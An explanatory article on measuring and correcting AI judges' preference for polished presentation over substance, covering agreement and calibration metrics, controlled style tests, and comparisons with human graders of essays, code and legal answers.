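# Calibrating AI judges against human graders to correct a preference for polish over depth

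## What an AI judge does and how polish is told apart from depth

An AI judge is a language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots, provide feedback for training other models, grade student work, and screen research ideas. Human experts remain the standard, but they are expensive and can assess far fewer texts than a model can.

Many AI judges score fluent, well-formatted or confident writing higher than its content deserves. Developers use human grades to try to correct this. They rewrite the judge's instructions, give it a list of criteria, show it graded examples, adjust its scores afterwards or retrain it. To know whether these methods work, they have to measure how presentation affects the judge's scores separately from how substance does. This is difficult because both are in the same text.

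### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole process as one line:

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the text under evaluation and *C* is the context around it, usually a prompt that sets out the task and the criteria. The symbol ⊕ joins the two, *P* is the probability distribution from which the model generates its answer, and *E* is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula does not separate the content of *x* from its wording.

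In pointwise, or absolute, scoring, an AI judge scores one text at a time, commonly on a scale of 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to read a user's question and one response, consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and output a single integer from 0 to 100. Clarity in that prompt includes being well organised and easy to understand, so the score is meant to reward some of what a reader might call polish.

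In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts written for the same task and returns A, B or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. The order of the texts can sway the result, so Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran every pair twice with the order reversed and combined the two runs. Some pairwise judges score each text and pick the one with the higher score, while others choose from a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while single-text scoring matters most where the grade must be meaningful on its own, as in educational feedback.

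How much polish counts depends partly on whether the judge compares two answers directly or scores each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, recorded which one each of four open models preferred, and then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. On another set of pairs, built to be equal in quality, separate scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed it. These results suggest that separate scoring is less swayed by polish, but it may miss small differences in depth as well as in tone, because the judge has no second text to compare.

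### Two meanings of calibration

One of the two meanings of "calibration" in this field is fitting a judge's verdicts to human grades. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, recommends calibrating model graders against human experts until the two diverge little. This requires a calibration set, a collection of texts that both people and the judge have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to estimate how often a judge accepts what people accept and how often it rejects what people reject, then uses those rates to correct the judge's totals.

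The other meaning concerns confidence. A judge is calibrated in this sense if, of all the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% turn out right. The usual measure is expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\right|$$

To measure calibration error, one sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A judge that states 90% confidence on a hundred verdicts and gets seventy right has an error of 0.20. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama model state its own confidence, and found errors of 0.13 on questions of correctness and 0.12 on questions of human preference. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this measure and four others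 to 14 models.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats measuring a judge's confidence as a separate problem from measuring its agreement with people. For example, if a judge always picks the longer text, is right 60% of the time, and reports 60% confidence every time, its expected calibration error is zero even though it responds only to length. So when the aim is to correct a preference for polish, calibration has to mean fitting the judge's verdicts to human grades.

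### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure of that fit is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. If a teacher and an AI judge make the same pass-or-fail decision on 85 out of 100 essays, the agreement rate is 85%.

Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

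where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. If the teacher and the judge each pass 90% of essays, they would coincide on 82% of them even when deciding at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. On the scale in common use, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement.

Rank correlation measures whether two graders put texts in the same order. Spearman's version uses each text's rank. Kendall's version, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains, compares the number of pairs that both graders order the same way with the number they order differently. If a teacher gives three essays 4, 5 and 6 and the judge gives them 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the agreement rate is 0.

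These measures can give different results on real data. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two best judges agreed with human raters 79% of the time, but kappa between humans and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, and Spearman's correlation from 0.50 to 0.62. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) warn against ordinary linear correlation for a similar reason. In their hypothetical example, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45.

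A high agreement score applies only to the texts it was measured on. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement rate of 0.83 between judges and experts across 13 studies. It also reports that one strong model's kappa on checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers perturbed the concepts. Agreement scores also don't show why a judge agreed. If the deeper essays in a calibration set are also better formatted, a judge that responds only to formatting will still agree closely with the human graders.

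### Where polish ends and depth begins

Polish covers the features of presentation that can change while the content stays the same, such as fluency, formatting, length, confident tone and technical vocabulary. Depth is the substance that a grader's task calls for, such as sound reasoning, evidence, insight and completeness. Style bias occurs when presentation alone changes a judge's verdict. Some features belong to both polish and depth.

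A judge that rewards headings is not always making a mistake, because some headings add information. Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley (2012), in *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, contrast two cases. The heading "Alternative Energy Sources" above a paragraph that opens "Several alternative energy sources are available" adds nothing, and an editor can delete it without losing information. The heading "Air Flow: Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing" presents the section's main conclusion, so deleting it removes part of the argument if the paragraph below never repeats that conclusion. Even a redundant heading can help readers. In the experiment behind *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies* (2001), students who had headings, training in outlining, or both remembered a text's topics and their organisation better than students who had neither.

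*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities like correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Repeating an answer three times made it longer but added no new information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won. So at least part of the apparent preference for length is a preference for the added information, though a statistical measure of information cannot distinguish useful facts from useless ones.

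Educational researchers debated whether longer writing is better long before AI judges arrived. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, distinguish length as an appropriate heuristic from length as a source of biased judgment. Which one it is depends on the genre, since an argumentative essay needs room to develop its case, while an e-mail should be short. They also ran an experiment with essays of different lengths that experts had scored equally, but they acknowledge that if experts themselves favour length, those essays were not really equal in quality.

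The most workable way to tell polish from depth is to define the task first. Tripathi and colleagues count a feature as a distractor only if it has no bearing on the criterion the judge must apply. By that rule, a heading can be polish when the judge is grading reasoning, but part of the substance when it is grading teaching materials.

### Three controlled tests

Once the criterion is fixed, a researcher can vary presentation and substance independently. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the relevant comparisons with three short texts, scored by a reward model. A reward model is trained on preferences, and its scores are used to train another model.

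| Text about Schrödinger's cat | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: the "entanglement" sentence plus a closing clause on the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Change the content and keep the style, and the score moves by 0.01, although one sentence is true and the other false. Lengthen the false sentence, and the score rises by 0.19. Then set the short true sentence against the long false one, and the false one wins. Such a match, between a deeper plain text and a shallower polished one, is a conflict pair. (The closing clause does make a small claim of its own, so the lengthening is not a pure change of style.)

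Liu and colleagues built the same comparisons on a larger scale. They produced each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup that creates headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the richer style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect answer has the richer style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a model that relies on length or Markdown does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest reward models of 2024, was right on only 46.6% of the hard pairs, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

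Such a test is meaningful only if the researcher knows independently which text is better. To ensure this, Tripathi and colleagues gave each task three formatting instructions that a program can check. Their weaker texts broke one, two or all three instructions, and they then rewrote those texts in an assertive tone. A judge failed if it rated the assertive text that broke instructions above the plain text that followed them.

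The hardest part is changing style without changing anything else. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it changes more than they intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they had told it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the target feature with the effect of cleaner spelling. To fix this, they rewrite the text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Because both have clean spelling, the side effect cancels out.

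The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the feature under test. The first condition looks doubtful for length, since a model told to expand a text may well invent content that a model told to shorten one would not. A check with human readers helps. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges identical content with and without Markdown, and also had two people compare a sample of the pairs, in case the formatting really made the text easier to read.

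### Turning the tests into numbers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, whose SciStyleBench benchmark tests judges of scientific ideas, supply a measure for each test. Let *J* be the judge's score. The Style Bias Index (SBI) covers changes of style alone:

$$SBI = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,(J_{styled} - J_{plain}) - (J_{paraphrase} - J_{plain})\,\right|$$

The average runs over all ideas and all scored qualities, such as novelty and rigour. The paraphrase controls for the effects of rewriting itself. The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the styled text's score and the paraphrase's score. A lower index is better. Because the formula takes absolute values, a judge that adds a point for grand language gets the same result as one that deducts a point for it, and random variation in the scores also raises the index.

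The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) covers changes of content. It is the share of pairs in which the text with stronger substance, *a*, scores above the weaker one, *b*:

$$SRR = \frac{1}{|Q_{sub}|}\sum_{(a,b)} \mathbf{1}\{J(a) > J(b)\}$$

The pairs set an enriched idea against the plain one, and the plain one against a version without its supporting substance or with a flaw in its logic. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same calculation on conflict pairs, where *h* is the deep plain text and *l* the shallow polished one:

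$$AWR = \frac{1}{|Q_{adv}|}\sum_{(h,l)} \mathbf{1}\{J(h) > J(l)\}$$

Higher is better for both, and a tie counts as a miss.

A judge that gave every text 7 out of 10 would have a perfect SBI of |7 − 7| = 0, because restyling would never change its score. But its SRR and AWR would also be 0, because 7 is never greater than 7. A judge can therefore show no style bias while failing to recognise depth. Real judges can come close to this. In one of Ji and colleagues' settings, OpenReviewer, a model tuned to review papers, scored 0.078 on SBI and 0 on both SRR and AWR.

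The table below shows other hypothetical judges, which fail in different ways. Each judge scores a sound argument and a flawed one, each in a plain and a polished version. The plain version also serves as the paraphrase.

| Judge | Sound, plain | Sound, polished | Flawed, plain | Flawed, polished | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards polish | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
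| Penalises polish | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to content only | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge that penalises polish recognises substance and ranks every conflict pair correctly, yet it gives a sound, well-written argument a 5 and a flawed, plain one a 6. The AWR cannot detect this fault, because its conflict pairs always put the polish on the shallow text. The SBI does detect it, but only the sign of the difference between the styled and plain scores, here −3, shows that the fault is over-correction. A successful fix must therefore pass all three tests, and checking it should include the direction of the remaining bias as well as its size.

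## Where AI judges and human graders part ways over polish

The tests described so far use texts built so that style and substance vary separately. Real essays, reports and programs are not built this way, so researchers compare a judge's verdicts on them with those of human graders and look for features of presentation that correlate with the disagreements. This cannot prove that a feature caused a verdict, since a longer essay may also be a better one. But if the judge gives credit for length and people reading the same essays do not, style bias becomes a likely explanation.

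### Vocabulary and length in university essays

*AI in University Assessment*, from the Cambridge-led research project OpRaise, compares AI and human marking of psychology essays. At three British universities, 125 students contributed 761 essays that examiners had already marked out of 100 in the normal way. Three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same essays. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the rubric the prompt included, whether it gave the usual spread of marks, and how it told the model to reason before choosing a mark. They picked each model's best prompt using a calibration set of 153 essays and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

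The table below compares that average with the examiners' marks. A degree band is one of the five British classes, from First to Fail. Quadratic weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to marks on a scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O_ij* is the share of essays to which the human gives mark *i* and the judge gives mark *j*, and *E_ij* is the share expected by chance. The formula squares the gap between the marks, so a ten-mark disagreement counts a hundred times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

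| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

At Cambridge, the kappa came close to what two human markers would be expected to reach, but it fell short at the other two universities. All of these results may be slightly inflated, because they include the 153 essays that the researchers used to choose the prompts.

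OpRaise also measured each essay's length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, and how explicitly it connected its ideas. AI marks tended to rise with each of these. The effects were small, and the strongest was for vocabulary range, which affected Gemini's and Claude's marks more than GPT-5.4's. The examiners' marks had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. In an announcement from the University of Cambridge (2026), the project's leader, Deborah Talmi, said that relying on the models would favour "linguistic style over the substance of sound academic judgement".

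Part of this contrast may be statistical, because human essay marks are noisy and noise weakens any correlation with them. Some of the measures also reflect both polish and depth, since a word like "therefore" can mark a real step in an argument or be added to a list of facts for style. Still, if a wide vocabulary were mainly a sign of deep thinking, examiners looking for deep thinking should have rewarded it too.

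Using several AI judges does not solve the problem, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from model to model, not a preference they all share. Weighted kappa between any two of the three models was above 0.74, higher than their combined agreement with examiners at any of the universities.

### Marks squeezed towards the middle

The same judges also avoided very high and very low marks. On average, every model gave several marks fewer than the examiners to essays the examiners marked at 75, and several more to essays they marked at 50. Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays had only 47% of the spread of the examiners' marks. Claude's marks for the Nottingham essays came closest, with 82%. Some of the 27 prompts told the model to correct this tendency, but it persisted even with the best prompts.

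Polish affects the ranking more when a judge uses a narrower range of marks. Suppose an impressive vocabulary earns an essay two extra marks. That will seldom change the ranking much if the class's marks span 20 points, but if a judge's marks for the same class span only 10, the two extra marks move the essay above about twice as many others.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found that AI judges compressed the range of marks even more. They used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each marked by one academic on seven criteria. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant then applied the same rubric in four set-ups, two of which added human marks or feedback as guidance. In the researchers' statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI judges, and one with a human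 mark of 80 would get about 67.

Each essay had only one human marker, so some of that flatness must come from noise in the human marks. Even if half of the variation in those marks were noise, though, a judge that measured quality perfectly would put the two essays about 15 marks apart. The judges' marks varied from essay to essay and were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the marking, so the judges were responding to something in the essays that had little to do with what the human marker valued. The researchers did not identify what it was.

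ChatGPT-4o's marks on individual criteria do not suggest that it simply prefers polish. When it had only the essay and the rubric, its overall marks averaged 1.2 points above the human marks, a difference that could be due to chance. But it marked "Presentation" 8 points too low, an error hidden in the overall marks because it marked other criteria too high. When it marked all 50 essays in one chat, it marked "Content" 16 points too high. It may have given a good content mark to any competent text on the right topic, though Kay and colleagues found no common feature that explained which criteria the judges marked accurately.

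### Thin essays and spelling mistakes

In school essays, the AI judges' errors disfavor longer work. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models, up to GPT-5 mini, and three Llama models, up to Llama 4 Scout, without extra training. The data included 3,352 essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10, each scored by two people, and 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, scored by experts.

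On the pupils' essays, the two human raters agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.72, while no model got above 0.30 with either rater. The best model result on the undergraduates' essays was 0.34. Some of this gap comes from how severely the models scored more than from how they ranked the essays. On one set of pupils' essays, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 with a human rater but a linear correlation of 0.57, so it often ranked the better essay higher even when its score was wrong.

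The researchers then read the essays on which models and people disagreed most. Many that people scored low were readable but short and gave little support for their claims. The models scored them higher than people did, and their feedback often included a comment that the essay addressed the question. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one language error, usually in spelling. The models often scored these essays lower than people did and included the errors in their feedback.

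This is also a preference for surface over substance, although it is the opposite of a simple preference for length. The models gave thin essays credit for being easy to read and visibly on topic, and took marks off developed essays for visible slips. In both cases they gave too little weight to how far the pupil had developed the argument. Human scores rose with length, while readability hardly changed between weak and strong essays. Length probably reflects substance here, and Fleckenstein and colleagues call it an appropriate heuristic when it does. Correcting these judges to penalise length would move their scores further from those of the human graders.

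A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that these judges also squeezed scores towards the middle. Weak essays tended to be short and strong ones long, so a judge that avoided extreme scores would look generous to short essays and harsh on long ones even if it ignored spelling. The feedback about spelling suggests that surface errors were a cause, but a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its score. To settle the matter, researchers would have to correct the spelling in the strong essays and have the judges score them again.

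Another reason AI judges are lenient towards thin work may be that they have trouble noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests this on AI-written clinical notes, some of which leave out facts from the consultation. In an exploratory test on 38 pairs of notes, a judge that checked notes in two stages scored 0.83 at telling the complete note from the incomplete one, where guessing would score 0.5. But it detected only 31% of the omissions when the researchers set it to raise false alarms about 9% of the time. An essay without a counter-argument poses a similar problem, because the omission doesn't make any sentence wrong.

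### Analysis that looks deep

So far, polish has meant wording and spelling. Among expert readers, the disagreement can be about what counts as insight. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares a single-prompt baseline with a pipeline of structured prompts for having a language model analyse a collection of documents. The pipeline makes the model identify hidden assumptions, look for what is missing, infer patterns and challenge its own conclusions. The experiments used 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

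AI judges from all three model families favoured the pipeline, by 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with the open model GLM-5. Four experts compared the analyses blind. Two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the pipeline for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

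The judges favored the pipeline most for surfacing assumptions. The experts who preferred the baseline thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A judge without a specialist's sense of what colleagues already know may therefore mistake common knowledge for a discovery. This goes beyond polish because the pipeline changed the content as well as the presentation, but the effect is similar, since the text looks deep without telling an expert anything new.

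When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only which analysis was better, judges from two model families still chose the pipeline's 96.2% of the time, so the rubric's wording did not create the preference. It is less certain whether the preference is a mistake, because four experts in three fields are too few to show what experts in general would choose, and one of the four agreed with the judges.

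An AI judge did better in another comparison of research reports. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared 10 pairs of reports by AI research systems, with five experts on each pair. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also matched the expert majority on 8 of the 10 pairs.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if it picks the consensus choice more consistently than they do. Suppose each expert has an independent 70% chance of picking the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a judge that always picks that report agrees with each of them 70% of the time. The observed agreement rates are almost exactly these, but with only 10 pairs, the plausible range for the judge's agreement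 is 54% to 80%.

### Explanations and readability in code

Programmers provide a different kind of comparison because they choose code they are about to use. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used about 500 such choices in each of three settings: automatic completions in a code editor, edits a developer had requested, and chatbot answers. They asked 13 judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, specialised judge models and reward models, to predict which of two options the developer had picked.

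Many judges changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the options. The table therefore gives two results for the best judge in each setting, one for consistent verdicts only and one for all pairs, with a changed verdict counted as wrong. The last column shows how often a majority of other people agreed with the original developer on a sample of 30 pairs.

| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts | Best judge, all pairs | Other people |
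|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities on which the options differed, such as error handling or clarity. A language model recorded which option in each pair had more of each quality. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. If a quality has a larger coefficient in a judge's model than in the developers' model, the judge gives it too much weight. Across the three settings, eight qualities showed a significant mismatch.

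In chat, the judges showed the familiar preference for polish. They put too much weight on explanation and too little on detail specific to the developer's problem, and they preferred longer explanations while developers preferred shorter ones. In completions and edits, though, the judges gave too little weight to clear, explicit code. Readability is also a kind of presentation, and here people cared about it more than the judges did. In one example, two completions solved the same problem about stock prices, but one spelled out the starting value and the other left it implicit in a loop. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the other.

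These coefficients depend on a language model's descriptions of the code, and they show association rather than cause. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) provides some causal evidence from an experiment that changed the appearance of programs in five languages without changing what they did. Longer variable names, comments that claimed authority and comments that declared the code correct usually raised the judges' scores. In some cases, a judge that had identified a program as wrong accepted it after one of these changes. The most effective changes thus included claims that a developer could check and find worthless.

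### Where judges match the experts

The strongest evidence in favour of AI judges comes from law. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. They then made 2,918 comparisons between anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student. When comparing an AI model's answer with a colleague's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time.

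The researchers then tested whether Llama-4 Maverick could stand in for the professors. For each professor, they took the pairs that professor had judged and found the majority choice of the other professors. They then counted how often the professor and the AI judge each matched that majority on those pairs. The judge matched the majority about as often as the professor closest to the consensus did, and more often than most of the others, so the researchers used it to rank newer models.

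The test left little room for polish to mislead the judge. The researchers told the AI models to roughly match the length of the professors' answers, usually 50 to 108 words, and standardised typography and formatting. A student writing an essay of several thousand words has far more opportunities to impress a judge with style.

The agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that agreement not corrected for chance overstates how well a judge tells answers apart. In the law study, a judge that always picked the AI answer over the human one would have matched about three in four of the professors' individual choices in those pairs without assessing legal quality.

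The professors' preferences were also somewhat related to presentation. Of the seven textual features that Salinas and colleagues measured, only length significantly raised an answer's chances of being preferred. Confident tone and visible organisation made no clear difference, and answers that were easier to read did worse. The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, but the judge may have agreed with the professors partly because both favoured longer answers.

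Another legal test, the compliance benchmark *EADC* (2026), also found close agreement. An AI judge's scores on 36 responses had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores and were only slightly higher on average. Each case lists the elements that a response must contain and those it must avoid, which leaves less for the judge to decide by general impression.

Agreement can be much weaker on longer legal reasoning, both among people and between people and models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which uses essays from the Thai bar exam, includes an answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 and three AI judges scored 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it omitted the decisive section of the law. Claude identified the same omission but rated the reasoning acceptable because the conclusion was right. The closer agreement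 among the AI judges does not make their scores more accurate. If the strict examiner was right, all three scored the answer far too high.

### What varies from case to case

Agreement between AI judges and human graders depends on the kind of work, even when the judges and the subject stay the same. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as judges of three kinds of physics work. On structured questions, the models ranked answers much as human markers did, with Spearman correlations above 0.6. The correlation was above 0.83 on 1,400 scientific plots, but close to zero on 55 scripts of five short essays each.

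Structured questions and plots have features that a marker can check, while an essay requires an overall judgement, which gives style more room to influence the mark. But the result for essays may partly reflect inconsistent human marks, since no judge can reliably reproduce a ranking on which the markers disagree. The structured answers also came from older AI models rather than from students. AI judges do not always give a narrower range of marks than humans, as they did for the psychology and bioscience essays. When these judges marked essays without guidance, their marks were harsher and more spread out than the human ones.

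A stronger judge model helps only to a degree. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They compared Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and successive versions of MiniMax M2 on four sets of judgments. Among neighbouring models, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement. Stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers, but the bias did not disappear. A developer who replaces a judge therefore needs to compare the new one with human graders again, even if it comes from the same company.

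Judges also reward a variety of surface features. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measures how well differences between two answers predict which one a judge chooses. Assertiveness predicted the choice 64.9% of the time, depth 64.7%, technical language 63.7%, formatting 61.2% and wordiness 58.7%. A deeper answer may also sound more assertive, so these percentages do not show how much each attribute would matter alone. But they suggest that correcting only for length could leave a judge's response to a confident tone almost unchanged.

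## What human grades reward, and what agreement with them can hide

Human graders respond to polish too. The more closely a developer fits an AI judge to their grades, the more the judge reproduces their preferences. Whether calibration removes a preference for polish therefore depends partly on who the graders are and which texts they graded.

### People also reward polish

Chatbot arenas offer one way to measure this taste. On these websites, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes give each model a rating, as in chess. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, divided that rating into a part that belongs to the model and a part that comes from features of its answers. Without the terms for particular tasks, their equation is:

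$$R^m(g) = R^m_{base} + \sum_j \alpha_j f_j(g)$$

*R* is the rating of model *m* in comparison *g*, *f_j* measures a feature such as length, and *α_j* is the weight that graders give to it. The weight is the same for every model, so it describes the graders. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated the weights for people from votes in Chatbot Arena and for AI judges from verdicts in the WildBench benchmark. The table shows how many rating points an average difference between two answers was worth.

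| Feature of the answer | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +40.8 | +48.5 |
| Readability | +10.8 | −3.9 |
| Repetition | −4.6 | +9.1 |
| Formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |

At the time, 50 points separated the first model in Chatbot Arena from the tenth, so the effect of length was equal to most of that gap for both people and AI judges. On readability and repetition, people and AI judges had opposite preferences. The comparison isn't exact, because they assessed different sets of answers, and longer answers may also contain more content.

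More recent votes show that people still respond to presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used a similar model to analyse 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. An advantage of one standard deviation in variety of vocabulary was associated with 16.8% better odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. These effects are small, since 16.8% better odds raise an even chance of winning to 54%. In preferring varied vocabulary, though, the French voters were closer to the OpRaise project's AI judges than to its human examiners.

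Some voters may not have read closely. *compar:IA* (2026), the arena developers' own paper, acknowledges that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting. The advantage of bold text was 15.8% when people voted after a single question and only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the longer exchange may not have caused the drop for bold text.

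These voters may not have been making a mistake. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the effect of formatting from the ranking, its correlation with each of seven independent tests of ability fell slightly, though each difference could be due to chance. This may be because better models format their answers more clearly.

### How polish passes for substance

A separate grade for factual content can carry some of the same preference for length as an overall grade. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 to as many as four answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. The participants also rated how factual and informative their favourite answer was, and that rating rose with length but had almost no relationship with the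 density of numbers and names in the answer. The answers were short, though, with a median of 57 words, so the longer ones probably did tell people more.

One reason may be that substance is harder to check. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people who graded health chatbots found accuracy difficult to assess but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of grading and found that they tended to judge dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. An evaluator who counts references without checking them is rewarding polish, even though references are normally a sign of depth.

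Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of a confident tone. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and paid online workers to mark the errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed more factual errors than the researchers overall, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the workers' overall quality scores.

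The instructions changed content as well as tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The people who provided the "expert" labels also knew the hypothesis. But content alone doesn't easily explain why the two error counts moved in opposite directions, because fewer real errors should have led the workers to report fewer.

But people don't share every weakness of AI judges. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduates compared answers with and without four kinds of stock marker that had lowered an AI judge's scores, including appeals to authority and to majority opinion. The graduates' ratings stayed within 0.30 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale for overall quality, factual consistency, logic and completeness. Grades like theirs could help correct a judge's response to such markers.

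### What a perfectly fitted judge inherits

A simple model shows which human errors calibration can remove. Suppose a human grade *h* is made up of the text's depth *d*, its polish *p* multiplied by a bias *b* that all the graders share, and a random error *ε*:

$$h = d + b\,p + \varepsilon$$

A judge trained to predict these grades as accurately as possible learns to ignore *ε*, because random errors average out over many texts. Its best prediction is *d* + *bp*, which includes all of the shared bias. If graders add one point for polish, a plain essay with a depth of 7 gets 7, and a polished essay with a depth of 6.5 gets 7.5. A judge that reproduces the human grades perfectly will therefore choose the shallower essay.

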